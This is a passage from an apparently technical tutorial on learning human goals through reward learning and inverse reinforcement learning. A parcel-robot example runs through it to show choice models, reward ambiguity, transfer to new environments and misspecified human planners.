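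This can happen to the parcel robot. Suppose roadworks have closed the path, and the owner has goal L. Her only alternative to the lawn is a flowerbed, which also takes 2 minutes but adds 12 for damage under goal L and nothing under goal S. She crosses the lawn. With β = 1, the robot's conclusion depends on the options it thinks she had:

| Assumed choice set | P(L given lawn) |
|---|---|
| Lawn, flowerbed (correct) | 0.67 |
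| Lawn, path | 0.05 |
| Lawn, path, flowerbed | 0.09 |

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger choice set when in doubt, because this makes the disastrous cases less likely. This barely helps in the example, since the robot still assumes that the path was open. It also failed in one of their experiments. A simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, and the robot assumed a larger set that included other routes too, but the robot's regret was still 0.67.

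The robot can detect some of these errors. If the owner does something outside the assumed set, such as cutting through a neighbour's garden, the set must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend falling back on a safe default. If her action is in the set, the robot can't tell from it whether the set is wrong, so it is worth asking whether she could have taken the path that day.

### What people judge when they compare two clips

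Showing people two clips settles the choice set, but the designer must still decide what to assume people are judging. The most common assumption is that they add up the reward in each clip and tend to prefer the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this ignores where each clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but stops before the crash, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

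They propose that people judge regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If V*(s) is the best return achievable from state s, and chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is:

regret = V*(start) − (total reward in the clip + V*(end))

Under this reading, a decision's score is its expected result when chance is involved, so buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. The reading assumes that people can recognise good behaviour, which is harder in a task they do not know well.

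Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means fitting a reward model to human comparisons and training a policy against it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) suggests a third possibility, that people judge each action based on what they believe the trained agent will be able to do. A road along a cliff edge may be the best route for a perfect driver, but someone who expects the car to make mistakes will prefer a longer road inland.

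The same answer can point to different goals under these three readings. Suppose crossing the lawn damages it only in the second minute, on soft ground near the house, and turning back halfway does just as much damage. The owner watches two one-minute clips. In "Exit", the robot drives from the middle of the lawn to the door. In "Entry", it drives from the gate to the middle of the lawn. She prefers Exit.

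| What she judges | Exit's lead under S | Exit's lead under L | P(L given Exit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0 | −6 | 0.005 |
| Regret | 0 | 3 | 0.66 |
| Actions, given her beliefs about the robot | 9 | 15 | 0.50 |

Under the first reading, all the damage happens in Exit, so only an owner who doesn't care about the grass is likely to prefer it. Under the second, driving off the lawn is the best move from the middle, whereas driving onto it is a mistake if she has goal L. The same answer therefore makes S almost certain under the first reading but favours L under the second.

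In the third row, she believes the robot steers badly and gets stuck for 12 minutes on half of its crossings, so she expects it to take the path when it can. Exit scores 6 under either goal, because the robot steers well when she expected it to lose 6 minutes on average. Entry scores −3 under S and −9 under L, because it commits a robot she thinks steers badly to crossing the lawn. She would almost certainly prefer Exit whichever goal she had, so her answer reveals nothing about the goal.

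### Evidence about how people judge

Knox and colleagues tested the first two readings, total reward and regret, on a delivery game. Players drove a van around a grid, earning $50 for reaching the destination, losing $50 for hitting a sheep and paying a small amount for each move. The researchers taught people these amounts, showed them pairs of clips and kept 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They then measured how well each reading predicted the answers. The loss, where lower is better, was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret.

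Regret predicted people's answers better than the other reading did, but neither predicted them well. The losses correspond to a typical probability of about 0.57 for the answer people gave under regret and 0.54 under the other reading, compared with 0.50 for guessing. When the researchers used the answers to learn a reward function, regret led to near-optimal driving more often with little data, and both readings always did with a lot of data.

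Total reward also has a practical advantage over regret. To calculate regret, the learner must know the best achievable return, which changes every time it revises its estimate of the reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that total reward remains attractive because it is simpler to learn with and has more research behind it.

To test whether beliefs matter, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. One group first saw a video of the car driving safely, another saw it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, with a faster drive and a more cautious one in each pair. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

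People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The study is good evidence that beliefs about the agent can affect comparisons, but it does not show how large that effect is in ordinary data collection.

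The same researchers used a simulated grid with cliffs to measure how a judge's wrong beliefs about an agent's error rate affect the agent's return. When half of the agent's moves were subject to random errors, it earned −7.36 on average if the simulated judge knew this and −8.45 if the judge expected perfect play. With a perfect agent, a judge who expected that many errors reduced the return from 7.92 to 3.47. But at an error rate of 10%, the agent did better with a judge who expected perfect play (3.11) than with one who knew the rate (1.47).

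### What happens if the designer picks the wrong reading

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that a learner that misreads regret as total reward ends up estimating the optimal advantage, which is the expected return of an action minus that of the best action available in the same state. The best action always scores 0 and worse ones score less, so an agent that treats these numbers as rewards will still choose the right actions if the estimates are exact. If the estimates are slightly off, the best action in some state may score above 0, and an agent that can return to that state may be able to collect the surplus repeatedly.

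Even exact estimates can fail when the environment changes. Under goal L, the optimal advantage is −3 for the lawn and 0 for the path. If a diversion makes the path take 9 minutes, the lawn becomes the better route, with a return of −8 compared with −9 for the path. A robot that has stored −3 and 0 as its rewards will keep taking the path, because those numbers don't include a separate penalty for minutes.

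A designer can check which reading fits by giving people a practice task with known rewards, as Knox and colleagues did, and showing them pairs of clips with the same total reward but different starting or finishing positions. If people consistently favour the clip that leaves the robot better placed, they are not judging total reward alone. To check whether beliefs affect the answers, she can show some people recordings of the robot beforehand and see whether their answers change. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing such recordings during real data collection too, and choosing ones that represent how the current robot behaves, since showing only its best runs would mislead people about what it can do.

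## Working out which goals the feedback can tell apart

A choice model lets a robot weigh each piece of feedback as evidence about a person's goal, but two goals can make every possible piece of feedback exactly as likely as each other, so feedback can't tell them apart. Skalse and colleagues offer a way to find such goals and to check whether confusing them does any harm.

They treat a data source as a function f, which takes a reward function and returns the feedback that this reward would produce in unlimited amounts. A use of the learned reward is another function, g, which might return the best policy in a particular garden. The use tolerates the source's ambiguity if any two rewards that produce the same feedback also give the same result:

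f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

For example, goals S and M (a penalty of 1 for the lawn) are safe to confuse when the only routes are the lawn and the path, but not when there is also a gravel track.

A designer can use the same reasoning to rank data sources by ambiguity. If the designer can compute one kind of feedback from another, the computed kind is at least as ambiguous as the original. For example, a designer can rank a set of trips from their exact scores but cannot recover the scores from the ranking. The reasoning also applies inside a learning algorithm. An algorithm that works only from its estimates of each action's expected return cannot separate two goals that give every action the same expected return.

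### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone

Skalse and colleagues describe ambiguity by listing the changes to a reward that the feedback cannot reveal. The best known is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward to

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential of a state that ends the task is 0. Each state along the way adds its potential when the robot arrives and subtracts it when the robot leaves, so these terms cancel. Only the starting state's potential remains, so every trip from that state loses the same amount.

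Take goal L minute by minute, with all the damage in the second minute of a crossing, and ignore discounting:

| Reward | Lawn, minute 1 | Lawn, minute 2 | Lawn, whole trip | Path, whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal L | −1 | −7 | −8 | −5 |
| Φ = −6 in the middle of the lawn | −7 | −1 | −8 | −5 |
| The same, and Φ = 4 at the gate | −11 | −1 | −12 | −9 |

The potential in the middle of the lawn moves the penalty from the second minute to the first. The potential at the gate, where every trip starts, lowers the total reward of both routes by 4. The path's total remains 3 higher than the lawn's throughout.

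S′-redistribution (S′ stands for the next state) changes the reward in any way that keeps its average over the possible next states the same. Suppose crossing a lawn damages it half the time. An owner who minds the damage gives a reward of −12 when it happens and 0 otherwise, while an owner who minds the crossing itself gives −6 every time. Both rewards average −6, and the 2 minutes of travel bring the expected return of crossing the lawn to −8 in both cases.

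Optimality-preserving transformations include both of these, along with every other change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state. Such a transformation can assign any number Ψ(s) to each state as its new best achievable return. The new rewards must then make the average of R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) over next states equal to Ψ(s) for the optimal actions and less than Ψ(s) for all others. With a single delivery, the path can therefore have any return, as long as the lawn's is lower.

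### What each kind of feedback leaves open

The table shows what remains undetermined when the learner has unlimited feedback and the right choice model. "Noisy" means Boltzmann-rational with a known β, and a fragment is a clip that can start and stop anywhere.

| Feedback | What it leaves undetermined | Enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Optimality-preserving transformations | Yes |
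| Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state; rewards for unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Scale and impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero | Not always |
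| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least scale, shaping with equal potential at every starting state, and unreachable transitions | Not always |

The row for optimal policies assumes that the person takes every optimal action some of the time. Without this assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour, because every action would be equally good. Skalse and colleagues give only a bound for the last row, and in some environments more remains undetermined than the row lists. If the owner doesn't see everything that happens, that adds ambiguity to any row.

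Comparisons between full trajectories reveal slightly more about starting states than a Boltzmann-rational policy does. Suppose some delivery trips start at the gate and others at the shed. Someone demonstrating a delivery does not choose where it starts, so her demonstrations reveal nothing about which start she prefers. Asking her to compare a trip from the gate with a trip from the shed does give information about that preference.

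Fragments can reveal still more, but this advantage depends on people judging them by total reward. Under goal L, the first minute on the lawn returns −1 and the second −7, and shaping can swap these numbers. An owner who judges by total reward would prefer the first minute before the swap and the second after it. But she may judge by regret instead, as the driving game of Knox and colleagues suggests. The first minute then has a regret of 3 and the second a regret of 0, with or without the swap, so her answers cannot tell the two versions of the goal apart.

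It also depends on comparing clips of different lengths. In their proof, Skalse and colleagues compare a single step with an empty clip, which shows whether the step's reward is above or below zero. If every clip lasts one minute, adding the same number to the reward for every minute changes no comparison. But it can change what the robot does. Adding 2 per minute to goal S turns −1 into +1, so the robot earns 5 on the path and 2 on the lawn. It would then take the path, which is slower, even though the owner cares only about speed.

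### Why mistakes carry information

Noisy comparisons rule out more goals than perfect ones. Suppose again that half of all crossings damage the lawn, and consider penalties of 12 and 4 for damage. An undamaged crossing returns −2, the path −5, and a damaged crossing −14 or −6. Under either penalty, a person who never makes mistakes ranks the undamaged crossing first, the path second, and the damaged crossing last. But the crossing averages −8 with the larger penalty, which makes the path better, and −4 with the smaller one, which makes crossing the lawn better. Since her ranking is the same in both cases, we can't tell from it which route is better.

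A Boltzmann-rational owner reveals the size of the penalty through her mistakes, because the log-odds of her choice equal β times the difference in returns. At β = 0.1, she prefers the path over a damaged crossing 71% of the time if the penalty is 12, but only 52% of the time if it is 4.

But learning from rare mistakes takes a lot of data. At β = 1, an owner with a penalty of 12 picks the damaged crossing about once in 8,100 comparisons, and an owner with a penalty of 13 about once in 22,000. If the owner is very reliable, it is easier to ask her about gambles. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless preferences between lotteries determine the reward except for its scale, potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable transitions. For example, the owner could choose between the path and a crossing with a known chance of damage. She switches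 to the path when the chance of damage exceeds 25% if her penalty is 12, or 75% if it is 4.

Mistakes are informative only if the learner knows the form of the noise. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets each comparison have its own default, a pull towards one option that has nothing to do with reward. It proves that any reward can then fit any set of choice probabilities. For example, an owner who picks the path 95.3% of the time may have goal L and no default or, with β = 1, goal S and a pull towards the path worth 6 units of log-odds. Neither more comparisons nor a larger model would show which goal she has.

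A similar problem arises if the learner tries to estimate both each option's reward and how noisy the judgements of it are. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, when the noise is Gaussian, comparisons alone cannot determine both. It solves this by also asking whether each option clears two fixed standards. If an owner judges a crossing to be better than −10 84% of the time and better than −8 50% of the time, the judgements must have a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of about 2.

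### When the environment changes

Shaping and redistribution do no harm while the robot stays in the environment where it learned. Suppose the owner then moves to a house with firmer ground, where only one crossing in ten damages the lawn.

| | Old garden (damage 50%) | New garden (damage 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn, −12 on damage | −8 | −3.2 |
| Lawn, −6 either way | −8 | −8 |
| Path | −5 | −5 |

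The owner's choices in the old garden fit both rewards equally well, but in the new garden the best route depends on which reward is correct. If the robot guesses wrongly, it loses 1.8 per trip by taking the path or 3 by taking the lawn.

Other rewards fit just as well and are much further off. If a damaged crossing returned −143 and an undamaged one 127, the average in the old garden would still be −8, but in the new garden it would be 100. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's transition probabilities differ between two environments, redistribution can give the action any expected reward in the new one without changing its expected reward in the old one. Redistribution would not change the demonstrations, so they cannot guarantee anything about such actions in the new environment.

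Asking the owner to compare two particular trips, an undamaged crossing and a trip by the path, works better here. If she minds the damage, the crossing returns −2 and she should prefer it. If she minds the crossing itself, the crossing returns −8 and she should prefer the path.

Allowing only rewards of the form R(s, a) would also rule out redistribution, but it assumes that the owner does not care what happens next, and shaping can then cause the same failure. Suppose a damaged lawn is a separate state, in which someone has to reseed at a penalty of 12. Giving that state a potential of −12 moves the penalty to the crossing. The learner can only assign the average penalty to the crossing, which is 6 in the old garden, and reseeding then carries no penalty. The robot would still use the penalty of 6 in the new garden, where the average is 1.2.

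*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an extreme case, a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability of each action. For an owner with goal L and β = 1, this reward is −3.05 for the lawn and −0.05 for the path. It reproduces her behaviour perfectly but fails in a new garden for the same reason as the optimal advantage does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that learning rewards of this form is equivalent to fitting the expert's actions directly. A reward model free to take this form may therefore transfer no better than a copy of the behaviour.

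### Observing people under different conditions

Watching the same person in a second environment can remove this ambiguity. Suppose the owner is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and minds the damage. She crosses the old lawn 4.7% of the time and the new one 85.8% of the time. If the path returns −5, these frequencies put the lawn's expected return at −8 in the old garden and −3.2 in the new one. Write x for the return of a damaged crossing and y for that of an undamaged one:

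0.5x + 0.5y = −8

0.1x + 0.9y = −3.2

The only solution is x = −14 and y = −2, so the penalty for damage is 12.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022) proved general results of this kind. Two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided that their transition probabilities differ sufficiently and the expert chooses with noise of a known form. If the transition probabilities differ only slightly, the estimates are poor. The penalty for damage is the difference between the two expected returns divided by the difference between the two damage probabilities. An error of 0.1 in one return therefore changes the estimated penalty by 0.25 when the gardens' damage probabilities are 50% and 10%, but by 2 when they are 50% and 45%.

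Observing people with different planning horizons can help tell goals apart, just as observing behavior in different environments can. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2024 proof that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both the reward and the discount factors. Suppose reseeding costs 12 and happens 20 minutes after the robot sets out. An owner with γ = 0.9 per minute would weigh this the same as an immediate penalty of about 1.5, so her choices cannot separate the two. An owner with γ = 0.99 would weigh the later cost at about 9.8, so her choices can distinguish it from the immediate penalty. This only helps if both owners have the same goal.

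If no second environment is available, many methods pick one reward from the ambiguous set by convention, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) calls normalisation. A common convention sets the reward of one action to zero in every state. In the reseeding example, setting the cost of reseeding to zero would select the reward that fails in the new garden. Normalisation makes the answer unique, but the answer transfers correctly only if the convention matches the person's goal.

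Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take such a normalisation as given and study the remaining statistical errors. The obvious procedure estimates the reward in the old environment and then uses it to plan in the new one. They show that when the estimate fails to satisfy exactly the equations linking rewards to long-run values, this error carries over into the plan roughly in proportion to its size. Solving the equations for both environments together cancels this leading effect. With unlimited data the two procedures give the same answer, so the joint method reduces sampling error but not ambiguity.

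### Choosing environments and questions

A learner that can choose where to watch the expert needs fewer demonstrations. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) showed that such a learner can identify the reward if it sees the expert's complete policy in each task it chooses. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies the more realistic case in which each choice yields only a few demonstrations. It is aimed at settings where the environment is easy to change but human time is scarce, such as a driving simulator that can vary the road conditions.

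Their algorithm first visits each available environment in turn, as a warm-up, to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that matter for good behaviour but remain uncertain. After the warm-up, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are. In a new environment, good behaviour may depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, which can cause a further loss that more demonstrations cannot remove.

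Villin and colleagues tested this with simulated experts in sets of ten random environments. They gave each learner 100 demonstrations and then tested it on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the "even" sets, the environments were all about equally different from one another, and in the "uneven" sets, some were near-duplicates and others were unusual.

| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
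|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Every environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learning in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the even sets, most of the gain came from using several environments at all. In the uneven sets, choosing among environments mattered much more, because visiting each in turn wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. Reward learning in a single environment did worse than copying the expert's actions, although the usual reason for learning a reward is that it should transfer. The version without a warm-up did best, but the guarantees do not cover it.

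In another test, with 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as visiting each maze in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes with no route to any goal, where an expert who wanders at random reveals that all the squares she can reach are worth the same to her. All these experiments used small environments and experts who chose exactly as the learner assumed. Villin and colleagues prove that if the expert departs from the model, the loss grows in proportion to how far her behaviour falls short of optimal.

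When the environment can't change, the robot can choose its questions instead. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe in *Asking Smarter Questions* that people who demonstrate a task attend to some aspects and neglect others. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from a person. Their method sorts the aspects of the task into three groups, based on the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's output on which aspects are relevant. It keeps what it learned about the aspects the person handled carefully, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then selects the pairs of trajectories expected to reduce its uncertainty most and asks the person to compare the two in each pair.

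In simulation, this recovered 13% more reward than a standard method after five questions and 11% more after ten. Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people, in which they added an explanation naming the neglected aspect. Both the corrected starting belief and the explanation improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. The study gave the robot the correct list of neglected aspects, so it did not test whether the robot could find them on its own.

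In simulation, the explanations helped at first, but when there was only one neglected aspect, the learned reward later got worse. If the parcel robot asks its owner to think only about the grass, she will say that less damage is better. Her answer won't show how many minutes she would give up to avoid damage, which the robot needs to know to choose between the lawn and the path. One participant in the study wasn't sure how much weight to give the named aspect against the others. To learn a trade-off, the robot has to ask questions in which the person weighs both sides.

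Adding another kind of feedback can also reduce ambiguity if it distinguishes goals that the first kind cannot. For example, comparisons of full trips can reveal redistribution that demonstrations cannot. But Skalse and colleagues note that most kinds of feedback leave similar ambiguities when the environment stays the same, so a designer may gain more by adding an environment. An assistant that also acts may be able to resolve ambiguity that a passive learner cannot.

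### Acting on a reward that remains ambiguous

Often the robot has to act without further feedback. Most algorithms then pick an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action or policy that minimizes the worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit.

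In the new garden, the candidates are −12 on damage and −6 either way. The robot's regret is:

| Choice | If −12 on damage | If −6 either way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Path | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Lawn with probability 0.375, otherwise path | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst case, here 1.125, the uninformativeness of the feedback for this use. Skalse and colleagues' test would only show that the old garden's data are not always good enough. The uninformativeness also measures how bad the worst case is, so the designer can compare it with the time it takes to ask the owner and see that a half-minute question is worth asking.

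The approach gives unlikely rewards the same influence as likely ones. Lazzati and Metelli chose it for cases where the designer has no probabilities for the candidates. If the designer does have them, maximising the expected return is the natural alternative. With equal probabilities, the lawn's expected return is −5.6 and the robot should always take the path. The approach also requires limits on the rewards. If the candidates included returns such as −143 and 127, every choice could lead to a very large loss. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by restricting every reward to the range from 0 to 1.

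The same approach can choose a reward instead of a policy, but that reward may not fit the feedback. Suppose the owner's penalty for the lawn must be either 0 or 6. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 3, which is not a possible penalty.

### Distances between rewards, and regret

A designer judging a learned reward needs to know how far it differs from the true one in ways that affect choices. Subtracting one from the other is misleading. For two routes, returns of −12 and −9 differ from −8 and −5 by 4 on each route, but the second route is better in both cases. Returns of −5.1 and −5 differ from −4.9 and −5 by only 0.2 on the first route, but that changes which route is better. Even then, the regret from choosing the wrong route is only 0.1.

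Two families of distances correct for this. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC, which removes differences due to potential shaping and scale before comparing two rewards. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) also removes differences due to S′-redistribution, and proves upper and lower bounds that tie its distances to worst-case regret. Removing redistribution requires the transition probabilities, so each distance applies to only one environment. For example, the rewards for damage and for crossing are at distance zero in the old garden and a nonzero distance apart in the new one.

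Statistical guarantees for reward learning have the same limitation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error of the estimated weights shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But they weight the errors by how strongly the expert's behaviour responds to each change in the reward. Changes that don't affect her behaviour get a weight of zero, so an estimate can converge quickly by this measure and still be wrong about everything her behaviour does not reveal.

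A low average error on the training data does not ensure low regret either. Suppose the owner has goal L and the robot can also drive through a flowerbed, which takes 2 minutes and does 12 units of damage. One training clip in a thousand shows this. The robot learns the correct returns for the lawn and the path, but it estimates the flowerbed's return at −4 instead of −14. Its average error per clip is only 0.01. Because −4 is higher than the path's −5, the robot drives through the flowerbed on every delivery, which is 9 worse than taking the path each time.

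With this mix of clips, the flowerbed cannot overtake the path unless the average error is at least 0.009. If only one clip in a million showed the flowerbed, an average error of 0.000009 would be enough. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that, in general, a sufficiently small expected error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed level of error there are data distributions under which regret can still be high. They find that similar problems persist when training penalises the policy for moving too far from a reference policy.

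To expose the flowerbed error, the designer should collect the trips that the trained robot makes and ask the owner to compare them with trips by the path. Testing the learned reward on more clips of the original kind would not expose the error, because those clips would hardly ever show it.

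## When the human does not choose as the model says

The learner can use a second garden or a well-chosen question to tell two goals apart only if it knows how the owner chooses. Real people forget things, act out of habit and give too little weight to what happens later, and no simple formula captures all of that. A designer therefore needs to know whether observation alone could reveal the right choice model, and how much a slightly wrong one can distort the inferred goal.

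### Behaviour fixes only a planner and a goal together

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's goal into behaviour. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R), and it includes the person's biases as well as her skill. Even if the robot knew the policy perfectly, it could not rule out any reward function, because there is always a planner that returns that policy for every reward function.

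Suppose the owner always takes the path. Here are four explanations:

| Owner | Planner | Reward for lawn, path | Best route under this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the better route | −8, −5 (goal L) | Path |
| Contrary | Takes the worse route | 8, 5 (goal L with the signs reversed) | Lawn |
| Habitual | Takes the path whatever the reward | 0, 0 | Either |
| Self-approving | Takes the better route | 0, 1 (a reward for doing whatever she does) | Path |

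All four assumptions about the owner predict the same trips. If she is rational but the robot takes her to be contrary, it crosses the lawn on every delivery and loses 3 each time. The harm is less obvious if it takes her to be self-approving. The robot then counts everything she does as right, including her mistakes, so it can never do better than she does.

A second garden helps with shaping and redistribution, but it doesn't help distinguish a rational owner from a contrary owner with the reverse goal, because the two behave identically in every garden.

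Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the robot follows, some reward function gives it a regret of at least half the largest possible. If the reward for each of two routes could be anything from −1 to 1, always picking the same route could lead to a regret of 2. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected regret to 1, which is the lowest limit the robot can guarantee.

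### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. To test whether this would work here, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Whatever the true planner and goal are, a few lines added to their program can run it, store the resulting policy, and relabel this as a planner that always follows the policy, with a reward of zero. The habitual explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the true one. The contrary explanation may need no extra length, since "choose the smaller of 8 and 5" is as short as "choose the larger of −8 and −5".

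They also argue that the true explanation is much longer than the shortest one, because it has to specify how far the person falls short in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The true planner would have to include the size of this effect, which seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The habitual explanation includes no such details, because no action is a mistake when every reward is zero.

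This part of the argument is a conjecture, and its weak point is that the behaviour is complicated too, so a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one that produces it. If people really do act by planning towards a goal, the shortest program for their behaviour may already contain the planner and the goal, which would make the habitual explanation slightly longer than the true one. A simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length, so ten extra bits would make the true explanation about 1,000 times as probable as the habitual one. But the prior would still not rule out the contrary explanation, which needs no extra bits.

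Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the habitual explanation, because it runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude it, but the robot could then explain some of the owner's trips by habit and the rest by a reward for doing what she does.

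The robot can still predict what the owner will do, because all these explanations give the same predictions. It needs to separate her planner from her goal only when it is supposed to do better than she does.

### Assumptions that settle the question

People judge what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation. These assumptions are hard to write down. Asking people which of their own actions were mistakes gives unstable answers, since even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

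Looking at how a person reaches a decision may help an observer infer their goal. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and in this hand the two goals are exact opposites. If she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when she expects to win, she wants the money. If she estimates them from Bob's confident manner and calls when she expects to lose, she wants to flatter him. This works only if the observer knows which part of her thinking represents her chance of winning, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for a labelled program.

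*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) is an attempt to learn the planner from data. It relies on two kinds of assumption. One is that the learner has examples of people acting on known goals, from which it can learn how they plan. The other is that people are close to Boltzmann-rational, so the learner can start from that model and adjust it to fit their behaviour.

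Knowing the owner's goal would help the parcel robot. Suppose she replaces the grass with artificial turf for a week. The robot takes her goal to be S because there is no grass to damage. A rational owner would then cross the lawn, while a habitual or contrary one would keep to the path. If she crosses, her earlier trips by the path were good evidence for goal L. But this conclusion relies on the robot's assumption that she would rather save three minutes than waste them, which it could not have learned from her behaviour.

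### Which errors do no harm

Every choice model is somewhat wrong, so it matters which errors still let a learner infer a useful reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied a learner that has unlimited data and picks any reward that fits the observed behaviour under its assumed model. They call the model robust to an error if every such reward has the same best policies as the true reward. A stricter standard requires every such reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

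| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Perfect choice | None | None |
| Maximal causal entropy (reward plus a bonus for unpredictability) | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

The first row shows that the learner can find the best policy even if the owner does not follow the Boltzmann formula. For example, she could take the better route 60% of the time, however much is at stake. But a learner that assumes perfect choice would have to conclude that the two routes are equally good if an owner with goal L crossed the lawn just once in a hundred trips.

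A wrong β does no harm when the learner has enough data. Ghosal and colleagues found large losses from overestimating β because their learner had less. Suppose an owner with goal L has β = 0.1 and the learner assumes 3. Each trip by the path adds 9 to the log-odds of L, and each crossing subtracts 9. The owner takes the path 57% of the time, so the log-odds of L rise by about 1.3 per trip on average and the learner eventually finds the right goal. Before then, a single crossing can still mislead it.

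A wrong β also distorts the learner's estimate of the stakes. If it assumes β = 1 for the same owner and lets the difference between the routes take any value, it will estimate that the path is better by 0.3 minutes instead of 3. It would then not spend half a minute on a question that could save her 3 minutes.

### An owner who discounts the damage

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose an owner has goal L and β = 1, but the damage to the grass appears later, and she gives it only 0.4 of its full weight. (Discounting by 4.5% a minute would do this to a penalty 20 minutes away.) The lawn is then worth −2 − 0.4 × 6 = −4.4 to her, compared with −5 for the path, so she crosses with probability

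1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)) = 0.65

The learner knows her β but assumes that she does not discount. After one crossing, it assigns a probability of 0.953 to goal S. Each further crossing adds 3 to the log-odds of S and each trip by the path subtracts 3, so the log-odds grow by about 0.87 per trip on average. After ten trips, the expected log-odds correspond to a probability above 0.999 for S, the wrong goal.

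With only two candidate goals, the learner would eventually settle on L if she gave the damage more than half its full weight, because she would then take the path most of the time. A learner that allowed a penalty of any size would have no such threshold. It would infer a penalty of 2.4 from her choices, and would then underestimate how much she minds damage that appears at once.

Whether the robot should cross the lawn depends on what the 0.4 means. If she cares less about later damage, the 0.4 is part of her goal, and crossing is right. If it is a weakness that she regrets when she sees the brown grass, it is part of the planner, and the robot should take the path. The robot cannot tell which it is from her trips. Goal S is wrong in both cases, and the robot would find this out if someone laid the 2.5-minute gravel track. Under S it would keep crossing the lawn, but she would prefer the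 track in either case.

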